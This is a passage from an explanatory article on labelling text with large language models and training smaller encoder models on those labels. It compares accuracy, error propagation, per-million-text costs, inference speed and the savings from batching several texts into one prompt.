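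| Encoder | 3,800 human labels ($316) | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels ($4) | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels ($28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |

The quality of the human labels probably explains why the two studies disagree. In the tweet study, two experts labelled every tweet, and the researchers dropped any tweet the experts disagreed on. In the TikTok study, only one crowd worker labelled each training comment, and the workers often disagreed with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43 to 0.49). On a difficult judgement, a large model can more easily compete with a single crowd worker than with two experts who agree.

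The prompt also affected the results. Hakimi and colleagues split the task into two questions: whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. With this prompt, GPT-5.2 marked 22% of the comments as hostile. With a single question it marked 30%, apparently because any negative comment that mentioned immigration could trigger the label. Encoders trained on 3,800 single-question labels scored 2 to 5 points lower than encoders trained on the same number of two-question labels.

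### Errors that pass from teacher to student

A student model can average out its teacher's random mistakes because they follow no pattern, but it learns consistent mistakes as if they were rules. If the teacher labels every review that praises the refund "positive", against the shop's rule, the student will do the same, however many reviews it is trained on.

In the TikTok study, for example, every version of the teacher labelled comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. These comments were too few to affect the overall scores, but a researcher who compared topics would draw a false conclusion about border control.

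The students were also more confident in their errors. Confidence was above 0.9 for 2–14% of errors by encoders trained on human labels, 11–30% by those trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% by those trained on Qwen3.5 122B's. A cascade would therefore miss more of the students' errors.

Better training methods reduce the damage from wrong teacher labels but don't eliminate it. In *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025), the teacher lists several plausible labels when it is uncertain, and the student learns to choose among them. For the battery review, a list of "service" and "product fault" contains the right answer even if the teacher's first choice was wrong. *LLM-Guided Co-Training for Text Classification* (2025) trains two students together and gives less weight to doubtful labels. Replacing the teacher's labels with human ones still lowered the error rate by 3.16%.

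### The price of a million labels

Ibrahim and Zaki recorded what they paid per 1,000 texts in September 2026, with one text in each prompt. The table scales their prices to a million texts. The last row is an illustration that assumes a rented GPU at $2 an hour and a fine-tuned small model that labels 3,000 texts a minute.

| Method | Per 1,000 texts | Per million texts |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | $0.027 | $27 |
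| Llama 4 Scout, hosted | $0.048 | $48 |
| Gemma 4 31B, hosted | $0.055 | $55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.443 | $443 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.024 | $1,024 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $6.080 | $6,080 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $7.897 | $7,897 |
| Fine-tuned small model on a rented GPU | $0.011 | $11 |

The hosted open-weight models in the study all had more than 10 billion parameters. The smaller open-weight models ran on the university's own machines, and nobody measured their cost. Jev's price implies that the instructions and text together averaged about 640 tokens, so a long codebook would cost much more. At Airbnb, the 2,700-word prompt quadrupled Jev's cost.

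The last row excludes the cost of human labels. At 8.3 cents each, as on TikTok, 1,500 labels cost about $125. For a single run over a million texts, fine-tuning is then more expensive than a cheap hosted model and much cheaper than a frontier one. The cheap hosted model also needs some human labels to measure its accuracy. At these prices, the choice between a cheap hosted model and a fine-tuned one should depend mostly on accuracy and the user's time.

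Speed can matter more than price. Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues measured 0.02 seconds per speech for the fine-tuned encoder, 0.6 to 1.4 seconds for most language models and 5.5 seconds for GPT-5. At those speeds, classifying a million speeches one at a time would take under six hours with the encoder, 7 to 16 days with most of the language models and about two months with GPT-5. Sending many requests in parallel reduces the total time but not the price.

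### When your own GPU becomes cheaper

A GPU that runs all day costs the same whether it is busy or idle, while a hosted model charges for each request. The two cost the same when

requests per minute = GPU cost per minute / price per request

Gibson and Elmalaha estimate that a GPU becomes cheaper than Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol at roughly 15 to 30 requests a minute. A million texts spread evenly over a 30-day month come to about 23 a minute, which is within that range. At thousands of requests a minute, the frontier models cost about a hundred times as much as the GPU, and the cheaper proprietary models cost nearly five times as much.

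These figures apply to a service that has to answer at any moment. A researcher with a fixed collection of texts can rent a GPU for just an afternoon, so the break-even point is far lower. Gibson and Elmalaha themselves recommend a frontier model with a good prompt for a service with little traffic or a policy that changes every week.

### Putting several texts in one prompt

Much of the cost of a hosted model comes from sending the same instructions again with every text. If a prompt holds *b* texts, then

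input tokens per text = tokens in the text + tokens in the instructions / *b*

If the instructions take 500 tokens and each text takes 100, classifying one text per prompt uses 600 tokens. This falls to 200 tokens per text with five texts per prompt, 120 with 25, and 105 with 100, so batches of 25 achieve nearly all of the possible saving. Batching saves less with providers that already discount repeated instructions, as some do.

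In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) tested batches of 1 to 1,000 tweets on eight hosted models. With up to 100 tweets per prompt, six of the eight lost less than two points of accuracy, and costs fell by more than 80%. Asking for up to ten variables at once changed accuracy by at most 2.2 points for every model except GPT-5-nano. The researchers estimate that coding 100,000 tweets on four variables with a mid-priced model would cost under $50 instead of about $337.

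Only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini got much worse, losing 27 to 36 points with 250 or more tweets per prompt and often returning replies that the software couldn't read. GPT-5-nano began to decline at just five tweets per prompt. Pipal and colleagues tested short English tweets and no small open-weight models, so the batch sizes they found safe may not be safe for a 4-billion-parameter model or for long documents. Before using batches, a user can label the same 200 texts one at a time and in groups of 25, then check whether accuracy falls and how many labels change.
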